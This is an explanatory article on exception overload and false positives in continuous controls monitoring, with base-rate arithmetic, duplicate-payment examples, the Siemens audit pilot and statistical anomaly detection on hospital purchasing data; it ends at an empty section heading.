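# Exception overload and false positives in automated controls monitoring

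## How automated monitoring raises exceptions, and why most are false

Continuous controls monitoring uses software to test an organisation's controls, system settings or transactions repeatedly against set criteria, without waiting for a periodic audit. A control is a rule or procedure meant to prevent or detect errors and misconduct, such as a requirement that two people approve every payment. When an item fails a test, the software marks it for a person to review. Auditors call the marked item an exception, and banks and trading firms call it an alert, whether or not anything is wrong with it. An exception that proves harmless on review is a false positive.

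Real faults are usually rare, and harmless exceptions tend to outnumber them many times over. Exception overload occurs when there are more exceptions than reviewers can properly investigate. In *Addressing the Exception Prioritization Problem in Continuous Auditing Systems With Thresholding*, Svanberg, Öhman and colleagues (2025) blame overload for much of the slow uptake of continuous auditing, because audit departments that cannot get through the exceptions go back to checking a small sample of records or turn the system off. They trace overload to rare faults combined with the fixed rules that most systems use.

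### One payment through the monitor

In a hypothetical case, a stationery supplier emails a state agency an invoice for $4,180, numbered INV-20417. A clerk enters it and the agency pays. Two weeks later, a paper copy of the same invoice arrives in the post, a different clerk types the number as INV20417, and the agency pays again.

Many accounting systems have a control against duplicate payments. Under the State of Ohio's *Duplicate Payments* (2021), a policy for state agencies, the system refuses to save a payment voucher with the same supplier number, invoice number and gross amount as another in the same business unit. But a control like this lets a duplicate through if its invoice number is missing a hyphen. Dishonest staff can exploit this deliberately. The Arizona Auditor General's *Fraud Prevention Alert* (2018) warns officials about transposed digits, added characters and altered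 punctuation, and suggests removing punctuation before comparing invoice numbers.

Monitoring comes after the control and checks payments that have already gone through. Each night a program copies the supplier, invoice number, date and amount of each of the day's payments from the accounting system. This copy is the data extract. The program then uses a rule to compare every payment with earlier ones. Auditors can match on any number of fields, and the more fields agree, the more likely a real duplicate is. Suppose this agency's rule ignores the invoice number and flags any payment made to the same supplier for the same amount within 60 days of an earlier one. Sixty days is the rule's threshold, the cut-off value that decides whether an item becomes an exception. The second $4,180 payment falls within the threshold, so the program puts it in a queue.

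A reviewer opens the exception, pulls both invoices and the delivery note, and sees one delivery and two payments. The reviewer then records a decision, called a disposition, to close the exception as harmless, correct it, or escalate it to someone senior. Here the agency corrects the error by asking for its money back. Ohio's budget office runs the analytics and emails each state agency a list of possible duplicates, copying the agency's chief fiscal officer if any single item reaches $10,000. The agency has ten business days to research each item and report whether it was a duplicate or a proper payment. If the agency hasn't answered after twenty days, the budget office contacts its director. The agency must recover the full amount of every confirmed duplicate, as a refund or a credit, and attach the proof to the voucher for the duplicate payment.

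The same rule also flags the rent. If the agency pays its landlord the same amount on the first of every month, each payment falls within 60 days of the last, and a reviewer has to open each one to find that nothing is wrong. Exempting regular payments would be risky because the agency could miss an overpayment, and the Massachusetts Comptroller's *Tips to Prevent Duplicate Payments* asks departments to monitor these recurring, identical amounts. The opposite mistake is a false negative, a real fault that the checks miss. If the stationery supplier appears in the agency's records under two supplier numbers, the rule never pairs the payments and so misses the duplicate.

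Some exceptions involve no broken rule. An anomaly is an exception that the software raises because a value departs from a statistical expectation, such as when an employee's overtime is far above that of everyone else in the same job. Perols and Murthy (2011), in *Information Fusion in Continuous Assurance*, include both kinds by defining exceptions as deviations from a benchmark, best practice, policy or rule. The arithmetic that follows applies to both.

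### Precision and the base rate

Three quantities determine precision, the share of exceptions that are real faults. The base rate, *b*, is the share of all items that are faulty. Recall, *r*, is the share of faulty items that the check flags. The false-positive rate, *f*, is the share of sound items that the check flags.

Out of *N* items, *bN* are faulty, and the check marks *r* of them, giving *rbN* real exceptions. The other (1 − *b*)*N* items are sound, and the check marks *f* of those, giving *f*(1 − *b*)*N* false positives. Precision is the first number divided by the sum of the two, and *N* cancels:

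precision = *rb* / (*rb* + *f*(1 − *b*))

For example, an organisation might make 100,000 payments a month, of which 100 are faulty, a base rate of 0.1%. If its rule catches 90 of the 100, recall is 90%. If the rule also flags 2% of the 99,900 sound payments, that adds 1,998 false positives, for a total of 2,088 exceptions. A reviewer who opens one at random has about a 4.3% chance (90 / 2,088) of finding a faulty payment.

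The rule judges 98% of payments correctly, but most of its exceptions are false because sound payments far outnumber faulty ones. A rule that never flagged anything would judge 99.9% correctly, so accuracy is a poor measure when faults are this rare. The ratio of real exceptions to false ones is *b*/(1 − *b*) multiplied by *r*/*f*. In the example, the rule is 45 times as likely to flag a faulty payment as a sound one, but sound payments are 999 times as common, so false positives outnumber real exceptions by about 22 to 1. For half the exceptions to be real at the same recall, the rule could flag only about 90 sound payments a month instead of 1,998.

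Raising recall to catch all 100 faults would only increase precision from 4.3% to 4.8%. The base rate has a much larger effect. If recall stays at 90% and the false-positive rate at 2%, precision is 83% when one payment in ten is faulty, 31% when one in a hundred is, and below 0.5% when one in ten thousand is. Svanberg and colleagues put typical fraud rates lower still, under 0.01%.

People who judge such figures by intuition usually ignore the base rate, a mistake known as the base-rate fallacy. Axelsson's *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000) shows how the base rate affects software that watches computer networks for break-ins. Its example is a small site that produces a million log records a day and suffers two intrusions, each leaving ten records, for a base rate of 2 in 100,000. Even if the detector catches every intrusion, two-thirds of its alarms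 will be real only if it flags no more than about one harmless record in 100,000. Cutting recall to 70% lowers that share only to 58%, but raising the false-positive rate to one in 1,000 lowers it to about 2%. Axelsson assumed these inputs rather than measuring them, and the share would be higher at a site with more frequent attacks. Most alarms can still be false when attacks are much more common. In the University of Texas at Austin's lecture slides *Intrusion Detection*, 1% of traffic is hostile and the detector is right 90% of the time on both hostile and harmless traffic, so about 92% of its alarms are false.

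"False-positive rate" here means the share of sound items that a check flags, which is 2% in the example. People also use the phrase for the share of exceptions that turn out to be false, which is 95.7% in the same example. Axelsson uses "false alarm rate" in both senses.

The Texas Comptroller's *Multi-Agency Desk Audit* (2020) provides real figures for duplicate payments. An analytical report covering three years of state spending flagged 367,847 possible duplicates at 170 agencies, worth about $922 million. The auditors requested paperwork for 663 of them from 17 agencies and found 61 actual duplicates, a precision of about 9%. (The audit report gives the number tested as 633 in one place, which hardly changes the result.) By value, precision was only about 0.6%, or some $56,500 out of $9.2 million. The auditors did not explain how they picked the 663, so the 9% may not hold for the other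 367,000, but it is roughly similar to the figure in the invented example.

### What four reviewers can clear

Precision matters partly because reviewing exceptions takes time. Suppose each takes 20 minutes, which is quick for someone who has to find two invoices and a delivery note. The month's 2,088 exceptions then need 696 hours. The organisation's four reviewers have 140 hours each for this work, or 560 in total, so they can review 1,680 exceptions and the other 408 stay in the queue.

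If reviewers pick the 1,680 exceptions at random, they find faults in the same proportion as in the whole queue, 4.3%, or about 72. Arizona's auditors recommend a representative sample when a test returns too many results. This is reasonable, and the faults in the sample allow an estimate of how many remain in the unread exceptions (here about 18). Svanberg and colleagues grant that random sampling is simple, representative and perhaps easier to reconcile with audit standards, but they reject it as a way of setting priorities because the sample has no higher a proportion of faults than the queue.

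The organisation could instead make the rule stricter by shortening the window from 60 days to 20, so that it no longer flags the monthly rent but still flags weekly deliveries of the same value. Suppose the stricter rule catches 70 of the 100 faults and flags 1% of the sound payments, or 999 of them. The total falls to 1,069 exceptions, which the team can review in full in 356 hours.

| | 60-day rule | 20-day rule |
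|---|---|---|
| Exceptions a month | 2,088 | 1,069 |
| Precision | 4.3% | 6.5% |
| Review hours needed (560 available) | 696 | 356 |
| Exceptions reviewed | 1,680 | 1,069 |
| Faults found | about 72 | 70 |
| Faults flagged but unread | about 18 | 0 |
| Faults never flagged | 10 | 30 |

The two rules find almost the same number of faults, because the number found equals the exceptions reviewed multiplied by precision. The 60-day rule gives the team a little over one and a half times as many exceptions to review, but exceptions from the 20-day rule are about one and a half times as likely to be real.

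The 60-day and 20-day rules find about the same number of faults here only because the team has four reviewers. The 60-day rule finds more once the team can read over 1,624 exceptions a month, which takes about 541 hours, and four reviewers can read just over that number. With three reviewers, the 60-day rule finds only about 54 faults, while the 20-day rule still finds 70. With five, the team can read all 2,088 exceptions the 60-day rule raises and find 90 faults. The choice of threshold therefore depends on how many hours the team has for review.

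The same four people could also use their time better by first reading the 1,069 exceptions that fall inside 20 days, then spending the spare 204 hours on a random 611 of the 1,019 that fall between 20 and 60 days. They would find the 70 faults plus about 12 more, with no new rule or staff. Most of the work on ranking exceptions is aimed at increasing this gain.

The two rules lose nearly the same number of faults (28 with the 60-day rule and 30 with the 20-day rule), but they leave very different records. The 60-day rule leaves 408 exceptions without a disposition at the end of the month, about 18 of which are duplicates that the software flagged and no one looked at. This is embarrassing, but anyone who inspects the department later can count the exceptions, and somebody could still work through them. With the 20-day rule, the queue is empty and the monthly report shows every exception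 reviewed, but the 30 missed duplicates appear nowhere. A manager comparing the two reports would naturally think the second department was better run.

### More rules, and controls that nobody follows

Most organisations run more than one rule. Suppose this one runs five, each of which independently flags 2% of sound payments. The probability that a sound payment passes all five is 0.98 to the fifth power, or about 90.4%. The other 9.6%, some 9,600 payments a month, become false positives. Even if the rules catch all 100 faults, precision falls to about 1%, and reviewing the exceptions takes more than 3,200 hours a month, or 23 reviewers. Rules that tend to flag the same payments would produce fewer exceptions. If the software raises a separate exception for each rule a payment breaks, the count is higher.

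It is also hard to predict what changing one rule will do. Svanberg and colleagues give the example of a purchasing system that flags amounts over $50,000, suppliers less than two years old, purchases without competitive bids, and suppliers in tax havens. A legitimate $75,000 purchase of computer equipment from a start-up triggers the first two rules. A $49,999 payment to a 25-month-old supplier in the Cayman Islands triggers neither of those rules. An auditor who finds 10,000 exceptions at $50,000 and raises the limit to $75,000 cannot tell how many will remain without running the system again, and the answer changes as the business grows. Svanberg and colleagues propose a single cut-off on an estimated probability of error, which is meant to eliminate this trial and error.

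The surplus exceptions described so far come from faults in the rule, but some come from the organisation's failure to follow its own controls. Suppose the software checks that two people approved each payment, and in one month 30,000 of 100,000 payments have only one approver. A reviewer who opens them will find that nearly all the money was owed and went to the right place, and may well close them as harmless. But all 30,000 breached the control. Precision is close to zero if the test was meant to find wrong payments, and 100% if it was meant to find missing approvals. If the team never settled which, the dispositions it records will be meaningless.

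For *Reducing Barriers to Adoption of CCM Through Alarm Management*, Best, Singh and Halliday (2023) interviewed six experienced assurance professionals in Australia. One described cases in which widespread non-compliance with policy or poorly managed controls caused so many alarms that staff switched them off. That would be a serious mistake, since the alarms were correct. Six interviews cannot show how common this is, but they do show that staff should find out why an alarm count is high before changing the rule.

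Breaking the count down by department can help distinguish a weak rule from weak agency checks. In the Texas sample, 18 of the 50 flagged payments at the Department of Public Safety were real duplicates, compared with 14 of 50 at the Department of State Health Services and none of 50 at Health and Human Services. A weak rule would tend to perform badly everywhere, so a spread this wide suggests that some agencies' own checks were weaker, though a different mix of payments could also produce it. Ohio's budget office deliberately looks for such patterns in both false positives and confirmed duplicates.

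In *Continuous Auditing and Monitoring* (2025), the Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA) advises auditors to expect many flagged transactions at first, and fewer as the organisation improves its controls and refines its analytics. That is surely right for the missing approvals, because the 30,000 exceptions will go away once people start signing. But better controls barely reduce the exceptions from the duplicate-payment rule. If they halve the number of duplicates from 100 to 50, the rule still flags 2% of the sound payments, so the queue shrinks only from 2,088 to 2,044 and precision drops to 2.2%. The remaining duplicates are harder to find among the false positives, and only a better rule will shorten the queue much.

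### Delay, ignoring and a looser threshold

Organisations that cannot review every exception usually let the queue grow, stop taking exceptions seriously, or change the threshold so that fewer arrive. They often do this without making a deliberate decision.

Delay is the most innocent of these. If the four reviewers work through the 60-day rule's exceptions in order of arrival, the backlog grows by 408 a month. After a year it stands at nearly 4,900, and a new exception waits almost three months. The team still finds about 72 faults a month, but finding them late costs money. In 2020 the Texas auditors examined payments that agencies had made between 2015 and 2018. When they reported, the agencies had recovered less than $5,000 of the $56,500 in duplicates from the sample. For 14 other payments the paperwork was missing or purged. The auditors had also asked the 17 agencies to look into a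 further 83,059 flagged payments themselves. The results for Health and Human Services and the Office of the Attorney General, which together held 79% of those payments, were "Undetermined".

Inattentive review is harder to see from outside than a backlog. Alert fatigue is the decline in attention and response among people who see many false positives. Axelsson believed that low precision would teach a security officer to disregard every alarm, even where the officer had ample time to investigate them all. He had no experiments on computer security to support this and relied on studies of operators in places such as power stations and paper mills. Researchers have since run experiments on auditors. If the four reviewers spend 15 minutes on each exception instead of 20, they finish all 2,088 in 522 hours. If hurrying makes them close one in five real duplicates as harmless, they find 72, the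 same number as when they left 408 exceptions unread. But 18 real duplicates are now recorded as reviewed and harmless, and anyone who later uses those decisions to improve the rule will be tuning it to pass real duplicates.

The remaining response is to loosen the threshold, which means letting more items pass without review. (The 20-day rule can be described as either a stricter match or a looser check.) This is not improper in itself, since the IIA expects auditors to strengthen or relax their thresholds over time. At the extreme, staff switch off whole groups of checks, which Siemens made easy for its auditors to do in an early pilot. Perols and Murthy object that this discards information the checks existed to collect. Computer security has the same dilemma. According to *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches*, acting on every signal is expensive when intruders are rare,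 but ignoring the signals makes the detector useless.

An organisation that has loosened a threshold can check what it is missing by reviewing a sample of items that fall just short of the cut-off, which is called below-threshold testing. For the 20-day rule, these are the matching payments between 20 and 60 days apart. There are 1,019 of them a month, including 20 duplicates. Reviewing a random sample of 100 would take 33 hours, much less time than the 20-day rule frees up, and would find two duplicates on average. It would not reveal any of the ten faults that neither rule catches. There is also about a one in eight chance that the sample would contain no duplicates, which would make the 20-day rule look safe.

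## Alarm overload in the Siemens control-monitoring pilot

Siemens, the German engineering group, had to plan for exception overload when its US internal IT audit department piloted continuous controls monitoring in the mid-2000s. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 requires outside auditors to sign off on the internal controls behind a listed company's financial statements. *Continuous IT System Auditing* (Walker, 2015), a master's thesis that draws on earlier studies of the project, reports that the department's existing methods were badly suited to the Act. Siemens ran its business on SAP, a suite of software modules for tasks such as purchasing and accounting. Auditing one site took almost 70 person-days and a team large enough to cover every module, so the auditors could reach each site only once in two years, which was too seldom to comply with the Act. They had to increase the frequency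 without hiring anyone.

### From audit step to automated test

Academic researchers and members of the department built the pilot together. *Continuous Monitoring of Business Process Controls* (Alles, Brennan and colleagues, 2018; first published in 2006) describes an independent system that ran on top of Siemens' own. It could read from the company's software but not change anything there.

A typical SAP control blocks payment of an invoice unless it matches both a purchase order and a record of goods received, which auditors call a three-way match. An auditor checking this by hand looks up the setting and compares it with company policy. To automate the step, someone records the value that policy requires, finds the table that stores the setting, and schedules a program to read the table and raise an exception if the values differ. According to Compact's *Continuous control monitoring*,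 SAP's Process Control software now does this and can also search the full history of changes to a table. Without the history, a nightly check would miss an employee who turned the match off on Tuesday morning, paid an invoice, and turned it back on before that evening.

Other audit steps have no required value to compare against, such as judging whether a manager's explanation for an unusual payment is believable. Alles and colleagues had to work out which steps could become formal rules. Because of cost and time constraints, they tried to stay close to the audit programme Siemens had already approved, but they found some redesign inevitable. They also concluded that people grossly underestimate how much of an auditor's procedure and judgement can become formal rules.

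Walker's figures fit that conclusion. The department first estimated that it could automate 25% of its audit actions and later found that it could automate 68%. Walker also reports that half the controls needed little or no change to work with the new system, and that another quarter could work with it after redesign. The two sets of figures need not agree, because the first counts audit actions, the second counts controls, and Walker takes them from different publications.

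Walker then estimates that 68% automation would save Siemens $53.4 million in the first year and $271 million over five years. These figures imply a compliance bill of $80 million a year, from which Walker subtracts only the $1 million cost of the system. The estimate assumes that an automated step needs no people, but someone has to review every exception it raises.

### Nightly tests and alarm floods

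Alles and colleagues call exceptions "audit alarms" and exception overload an "alarm flood". They count preventing alarm floods among the critical tasks in building such a system. One reason is that the tests run so often. Walker reports that many of the audit processes went from a two-year cycle to a daily one, so a test that an auditor used to perform once every two years now runs about 730 times in that period.

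Suppose the department has 100 tests for each of 50 sites, and 1% of the results are false positives. On the two-year cycle, the auditors get 2,500 results a year, of which 25 are false positives. If the same tests run every night with the same accuracy, they produce 5,000 results and 50 false positives a night, or 18,250 false positives a year. Each false positive may also take longer to clear, because an auditor on site can ask someone in person about an odd setting, while an auditor at headquarters has to write to the site and wait for a reply.

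A duplicate payment happens once, but a setting that departs from its required value triggers an alarm every night until someone changes the setting or updates the required value. A single departure that management has approved can therefore raise 365 alarms a year, unless the software identifies them as repeats.

Best and colleagues report that the Siemens department worried that auditors would ignore alarms or switch them off, especially when a system was new. The overload is probably worst then, because the software has not yet been set up to allow for approved deviations. A later paper, *How active learning and process mining can act as Continuous Auditing catalyst*, warns that alarm floods can incapacitate an internal audit department.

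Siemens was one of many companies trying continuous auditing. *Putting Continuous Auditing Theory into Practice* (Alles, Kogan and Vasarhelyi, 2018) cites a 2006 PricewaterhouseCoopers survey in which half the responding firms used some sort of continuous auditing technique and most of the rest planned to start soon. Those techniques could have been very limited, and almost twenty years later Svanberg and colleagues still described uptake as slow.

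### A hierarchy of alarms, and a destination for each

Alles and colleagues' approach to alarm floods uses the hierarchical structure of the alarms and routes each alarm according to people's roles. A hypothetical night at the 50 sites illustrates both. The tests raise 52 alarms, two of them real. Thirty of the false alarms have the same cause. Head office has raised the amount by which an invoice may exceed its purchase order, and 30 sites have adopted the new limit, but nobody has updated the value the tests require.

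A reviewer working from a flat list has to open all 30 alarms, but a hierarchy groups them under one heading for the invoice limit, where the reviewer can see the same new value at every site and close them together. This reduces the 52 alarms to 23 items and raises the share of items that are real faults from 3.8% to 8.7%, although the tests have not improved. Grouping works only if the 30 alarms are alike. If one site used the change as cover to set a limit ten times higher, a reviewer who closes the heading without checking the alarms under it also closes a real fault.

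Grouping also makes it easier to switch alarms off, since the pilot let auditors turn off whole groups of checks. The department had feared that its auditors would switch alarms off. Allowing it is still defensible, because software can record who turned off which group and when, whereas an auditor who ignores alarms leaves no trace. That record would belong in the system's audit trail, whose contents Alles and colleagues also discuss. It would help only if somebody read it and made sure that the group was turned back on.

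In the same example, routing might send three of the 23 items to the technicians who run the monitoring software, 14 to the SAP administrators at the sites, and six to the auditors. There are still 21 false positives, but they may take less time to review. If an auditor needs 20 minutes for each item, all 23 take 7 hours 40 minutes. If technicians and administrators recognise an approved change or a late data file within five minutes, the total falls to under three and a half hours, of which the auditors spend two. Routing saves time only because the recipients know more about the items they review. If they know no more than the auditors did, it only spreads the false positives over more people, each of whom still sees mostly false ones.

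Routing can reduce the number of alarms some recipients get if each role also has its own threshold. In an example from Best and colleagues, the board gets an alert only when more than 5% of employees have failed both a basic cybersecurity course and the last five phishing tests, in which the company sends staff fake scam emails. The chief information officer and the human resources director follow everyone who missed the training or failed the last two tests, so the board can safely get fewer alerts.

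A Siemens product for factories, separate from the audit pilot, shows how alarm routing can look more effective than it is. instrumentation.co.za (2017) reports that at the chemical company Evonik's oil-additives plant in Singapore, the product ranks alarms and sends them to the responsible staff or departments, and that the number reaching the control room fell by more than half. This surely helped the operators, but the figure covers only the control room, and some of the alarms that no longer reach it may have gone to other departments.

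Routing alarms also weakens the independence that Alles and colleagues built into the pilot. An administrator who turns off the three-way match to get a friend's invoice paid may also receive the alarm, and can close it as harmless. Walker similarly warns that an administrator who both collects and reviews system logs could manipulate them, so someone else should review them. The problem persists in SAP Process Control, which sends a failed test to the person responsible for the control. Auditors could guard against this by rechecking a sample of the alarms that administrators close.

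### Four levels of alarm at AT&T

Miklos Vasarhelyi, one of the researchers on the Siemens pilot, had worked on alarm levels years earlier, in a system for auditing the telephone company AT&T that he and his colleague Halper described in 1991. Vasarhelyi (1996) explains in *CPAS/CCM experiences* that the software copied figures from the company's routine reports to a separate workstation and checked whether they were consistent. In billing, for example, the dollars billed should equal the invoices received, minus those that failed checks, adjusted for any change in the invoices held back. A large enough discrepancy raised an alarm.

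Vasarhelyi considered several levels of alarm desirable. Minor alarms concern the auditing system itself, such as a report failing to arrive. Low-level operational alarms go to the managers who run the process. Higher-level alarms go to the auditor and trigger what he calls an "exception audit". The most serious alarms warn both the auditors and top management of a crisis. An alarm's level thus largely determines who receives it.

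The scheme depends on the thresholds that decide when an alarm sounds and at what level. Vasarhelyi thought most organisations probably lacked the data and experience to set them, and that running such a system would help them learn how. If so, the first thresholds are largely guesses, and reviewers receive the least reliable alarms just as they are forming an opinion of the system. He also admitted that his team did very little to validate the rules it built in.

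Vasarhelyi's long-distance billing example shows how a reasonable guess at an alarm range can produce false positives. Other telephone companies send in their call records on tapes, with an average of 2.3 tapes per dataset. The ratio is about 0.7 for independent telephone companies, however, and 2.7 for the regional Bell companies. If auditors set an alarm for any ratio outside 1.8 to 2.8, one of the ranges he mentions, and applied it to each supplier, normal deliveries from independent companies would trigger it every time. Separate ranges for the two groups would remove these false positives without making the check less sensitive to real faults. Statistical anomaly detection is partly an attempt to learn such ranges from the data.

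### Owners, trends and follow-up

The Australian professionals whom Best and colleagues interviewed in 2021 thought the risk of an alarm flood was greatest when nobody clearly understood what a test was for or why it mattered. Best and colleagues conclude that each test needs an owner, because people may otherwise ignore its alarms when there are many. Unlike someone who only receives the alarms, an owner can also fix or retire the test. The interviewee who described staff switching off alarms because there were so many also mentioned sending exceptions out as service desk tickets, which make someone accountable for acting on them.

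Another interviewee objected to raising an alarm at the first unusual event and preferred to follow a measure over time. A single exception might then raise no alarm, but more than three months of exceptions would. Suppose an organisation measures 100 sound controls a month, and each has a 10% chance of temporarily dipping below its target. Raising an alarm at the first breach gives about ten false positives a month. Waiting for four bad months in a row reduces this to about one false positive in eight years, if the dips are independent.

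But under the four-month rule, a control that breaks in January raises no alarm until April, and a one-off fraudulent payment never raises one. The rule also doesn't stop the alarms from the 30 sites with the new invoice limit, because an approved departure persists from month to month. Best and colleagues ask whether a control with a target of 95% compliance should raise an alarm when it misses the target, or only when it stays at 94%. The four-month rule would flag a steady 94% and ignore a single month at 60%, which is surely more worrying. A sensible rule would therefore also raise an alarm at once for a large enough drop.

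In slides for a symposium on continuous auditing, Steinberg lists "too many exceptions to follow up" as a lesson learnt. He advises starting with one to four tests, getting the business to follow up immediately, removing false positives early, and only then adding complexity. An exception that nobody reviews within a set period goes to someone more senior. With four tests instead of 100 at each of the 50 sites, the hypothetical department would get two false positives a night instead of 50. Siemens instead started with an audit programme written for a visit every two years.

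By 2008 Siemens had also installed software from ACL, which makes automated audit tools. Treasury & Risk's *Raising Red Flags* (2008) presents the installation as an example of ACL's large-scale work. The installation's size is not evidence that the pilot's hierarchy and routing worked.

Metcash, an Australian grocery and liquor wholesaler, offers a possible example of successful follow-up. Hardy and Laslett's (2015) *Continuous auditing and monitoring in practice* is a case study of its business assurance group, but the figures here come from the software vendor, in CaseWare Analytics' *Metcash achieves $1.8M in hard-dollar savings and stronger controls*. Metcash processed about $5.4 billion of transactions a year, and its staff had been handling exceptions slowly, using separate applications and Excel reports. The new software brought the data together and alerted staff by email or text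 message so that they could correct problems immediately. The claimed saving of $1.8 million is about one dollar in every 3,000 of a year's transactions, and the vendor had reason to choose its most flattering number. Even if the number is right, we can't tell from it how many harmless alerts the staff had to open.

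## Tuning anomaly detection on a hospital group's purchases

Vasarhelyi thought in 1996 that most organisations lacked the data to set alarm thresholds well, but he and other researchers from the Siemens pilot later had plenty. *Design and Evaluation of a Continuous Data Level Auditing System* (Kogan, Alles and colleagues, 2014) used the purchasing records of ten facilities in a hospital group from October 2003 to June 2004. Each purchasing activity, such as ordering, receiving or paying for goods, had between about 330,000 and 550,000 records. The researchers planted artificial errors in the data so that they knew what the software should find.

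### Rules first, statistics second

Kogan and colleagues use a two-layer design. The first layer tests single transactions against fixed rules, much like the duplicate-payment rule. The second adds up the remaining transactions and compares each day's total with a statistical forecast. They call a failure in the first layer an exception and a failure in the second an anomaly. An exception is much more helpful to a reviewer because it identifies a single transaction rather than a day's total.

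Each rule targets a particular risk, so a rule exception comes with a suspected cause. If the software flags a payment for goods that nobody recorded as received, the reviewer knows to look for a delivery note. An anomaly shows only that a value is far from the usual ones, as Tojiboyev (2025) points out in *Rule induction from exceptions and outliers for continuous auditing*, and the reviewer has to work out why. When the value is a daily total, the reviewer must first find which transactions made it unusual. The hospital group's figures work out to roughly 1,200 to 2,000 records per activity per calendar day, or 120 to 200 for an average facility.

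A conventional audit works in the opposite order. Auditors first compare totals and ratios to see which parts of the business look odd, then examine a sample of transactions there, because examining transactions by hand is expensive. Software can test every transaction at almost no cost, so it doesn't need to narrow the search first.

Running the rules first also removes errors that would distort the statistical model. Suppose a clerk enters a $4,180 payment as $418,000. If the record stays in, the day's total is $413,820 too high, and a model that learns from that day will treat large swings as normal. A rule comparing the payment with its purchase order catches the mistake and identifies the exact record. The statistical layer then searches for what no rule covers, which is why Tojiboyev calls it a "sweeping" layer.

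The argument doesn't account for reviewers falling behind on the exceptions, though. When they do, the software must either include unreviewed exceptions in its totals or leave all exceptions out. Leaving them out removes many sound records along with the faulty ones. If a large, legitimate order is left out of the totals but its payment is included, the payment will look unexplained.

### Forecasting a day's payments

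Purchasing has a natural sequence. A hospital orders supplies, receives them some days later, and pays some days after that, so earlier orders and deliveries help predict today's payments. In its simplest form, the forecast is:

V(t) = a + b × O(t − m) + c × R(t − n) + e(t)

V(t) is the total value of vouchers paid on day t. O(t − m) is the total ordered m days earlier, and R(t − n) is the total received n days earlier. The constants a, b and c come from past data, and e(t) is the part of V(t) that the forecast does not explain.

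For example, suppose a facility's past records give a = $30,000, b = 0.2 with a delay of 14 working days, and c = 0.6 with a delay of five. If the facility ordered $500,000 of goods 14 working days ago and received $450,000 five working days ago, the forecast for today is $30,000 + $100,000 + $270,000, or $400,000. The software compares this with what the facility actually paid and treats the total as an anomaly if the difference falls outside an acceptable range.

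The forecasts from Kogan and colleagues' models were typically wrong by about 40%. On a $400,000 day that is $160,000, which would hide the duplicate $4,180 stationery payment. It would take 38 such duplicates on the same day to equal one ordinary forecasting error. Daily totals can therefore reveal a very large fault, or many small ones at once, but they are close to useless for finding the errors that a duplicate-payment rule finds.

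This limits how much adjusting the range can help, but it doesn't necessarily mean the researchers chose bad models. Hospitals buy irregularly, and when a supplier sends invoices in a monthly batch, earlier orders don't predict the exact day of the resulting spike.

### How wide to make the acceptable range

Widening the range reduces false positives but misses more faults, just as shortening the duplicate rule's window did. The increase in missed faults depends on the forecast error, and a worked example shows how severe it is when that error is 40%.

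Assume the errors follow a bell curve, so that an average miss of 40% corresponds to a standard deviation of about 50%, or $200,000 on a $400,000 forecast. Suppose a department forecasts three activities at each of ten facilities on 250 working days a year. That makes 7,500 totals, and for simplicity each has a forecast of $400,000. Suppose also that a reviewer investigates an anomaly by checking the 50 largest transactions behind it, at five minutes each, which takes a little over four hours.

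| Acceptable range | False positives a year | Review hours a month | $200,000 faults missed | $400,000 faults missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $200,000 to $600,000 | 2,380 | 826 | 48% | 16% |
| $100,000 to $700,000 | 1,002 | 348 | 69% | 31% |
| $0 to $800,000 | 341 | 118 | 84% | 50% |

The faults in the last two columns are overpayments that fall on a single day. With the widest range, the department misses half of the faults that double a day's spending. With the narrowest, it catches most of those but still misses nearly half of the $200,000 faults, and the reviewing takes 826 hours a month, more than the four reviewers from the earlier example have available.

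The widest range also has a lower limit of zero, so a day on which a facility paid nothing would pass, even if the payment system had failed. A separate rule could easily cover that case, and probably should.

Because large faults are rare, false positives far outnumber real faults whichever range the department picks. If one $400,000 fault occurs each month, the widest range produces about 57 false positives for every fault it flags, and the narrowest produces about 235.

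The best solution is a better forecast. If the department halved the forecast error, it could halve the width of the range without adding false positives, and the $200,000 faults would become as easy to find as the $400,000 ones are now.

### Adding up by week, or by type of transaction

Adding up more transactions at a time also makes the forecast steadier. A payment that slips from Thursday to Friday doesn't change the weekly total, but it can disturb two daily totals. If the daily errors in the example are independent, the standard deviation of a five-day total is about $447,000 on a forecast of $2 million, or 22%, compared with 50% for a daily total. The department would also have only a fifth as many totals to check. With a range of two standard deviations on either side, the same as the widest range in the table, it would get 68 false positives a year instead of 341.

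Most of that gain comes from checking less often. The chance of missing a one-day fault of $400,000 rises from 50% with daily totals to 86% with weekly totals, because $400,000 is smaller relative to the usual error in the weekly total. Weekly totals are better at catching small faults that persist. If a supplier overcharges a facility by $80,000 every day, the weekly check is three times as likely to flag an affected week as a normal one, while the daily check is only about 1.4 times as likely to flag an affected day. A department worried about both kinds of fault could reasonably run both checks, but it would get false positives from both. With weekly totals, a fault on Monday also goes unnoticed until at least the end of the week.

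Svanberg and colleagues consider this sort of aggregation a poor answer to exception overload. Treating thousands of events as one reduces the number of alerts, they acknowledge, but it also discards the detail of each transaction. They cite earlier research suggesting that errors increase as data become more aggregated. They also say the accuracy of heavily aggregated analytical procedures can be as low as 50%, although a single accuracy figure is not very informative when faults are rare.

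When software aggregates transactions before testing them, a small fault may never raise an alarm for a reviewer to examine. The Siemens pilot instead grouped alarms after the tests had raised them, so a reviewer could still open a heading and look at each alarm.

The amount of detail lost depends on what the software adds together. In *Design and evaluation of an advanced continuous data level auditing system*, Yoon, Liu and colleagues (2021) proposed a more selective version and tested it on a construction company's journal entries, the individual postings in its accounts. They use rules to sort the entries into types of business activity before adding them up. An entry that fits none of the types counts as an exception because it is unusual, even if it breaks no control. A second layer checks for control violations, and a third for statistical departures from the company's normal behaviour.

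Sorting payments by type before checking them can make faults easier to detect. Suppose the $400,000 of daily payments consists of four types averaging $100,000 each, whose forecast errors are independent and equally large. Each type then has a standard deviation of $100,000, compared with $200,000 for the total. A $200,000 fault in one type is two standard deviations from that type's forecast but only one from the forecast for the total. With ranges of two standard deviations, the department would miss about half of such faults when it checks the types separately, and 84% when it checks only the total. Checking by type also reveals a payment posted to the wrong type, which leaves the total unchanged.

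Monitoring four times as many totals produces about four times as many false positives. The increase may matter less than it seems, since each false positive involves only a quarter of the transactions and should be quicker to check. An anomaly in "medical equipment" also gives the reviewer a better idea of where to start than one in "payments".

Yoon and colleagues report that their framework makes audits more effective and efficient. Svanberg and colleagues read the work less favourably, saying it found that aggregated data can reduce an audit's effectiveness and that a higher level of abstraction may let many errors through. Both can be true if sorting entries well recovers some of the accuracy lost by adding them up. But the evidence comes from one company, and the right level of detail for a builder's journal entries could easily be wrong for a hospital's vouchers.

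### Correcting a fault before the next run

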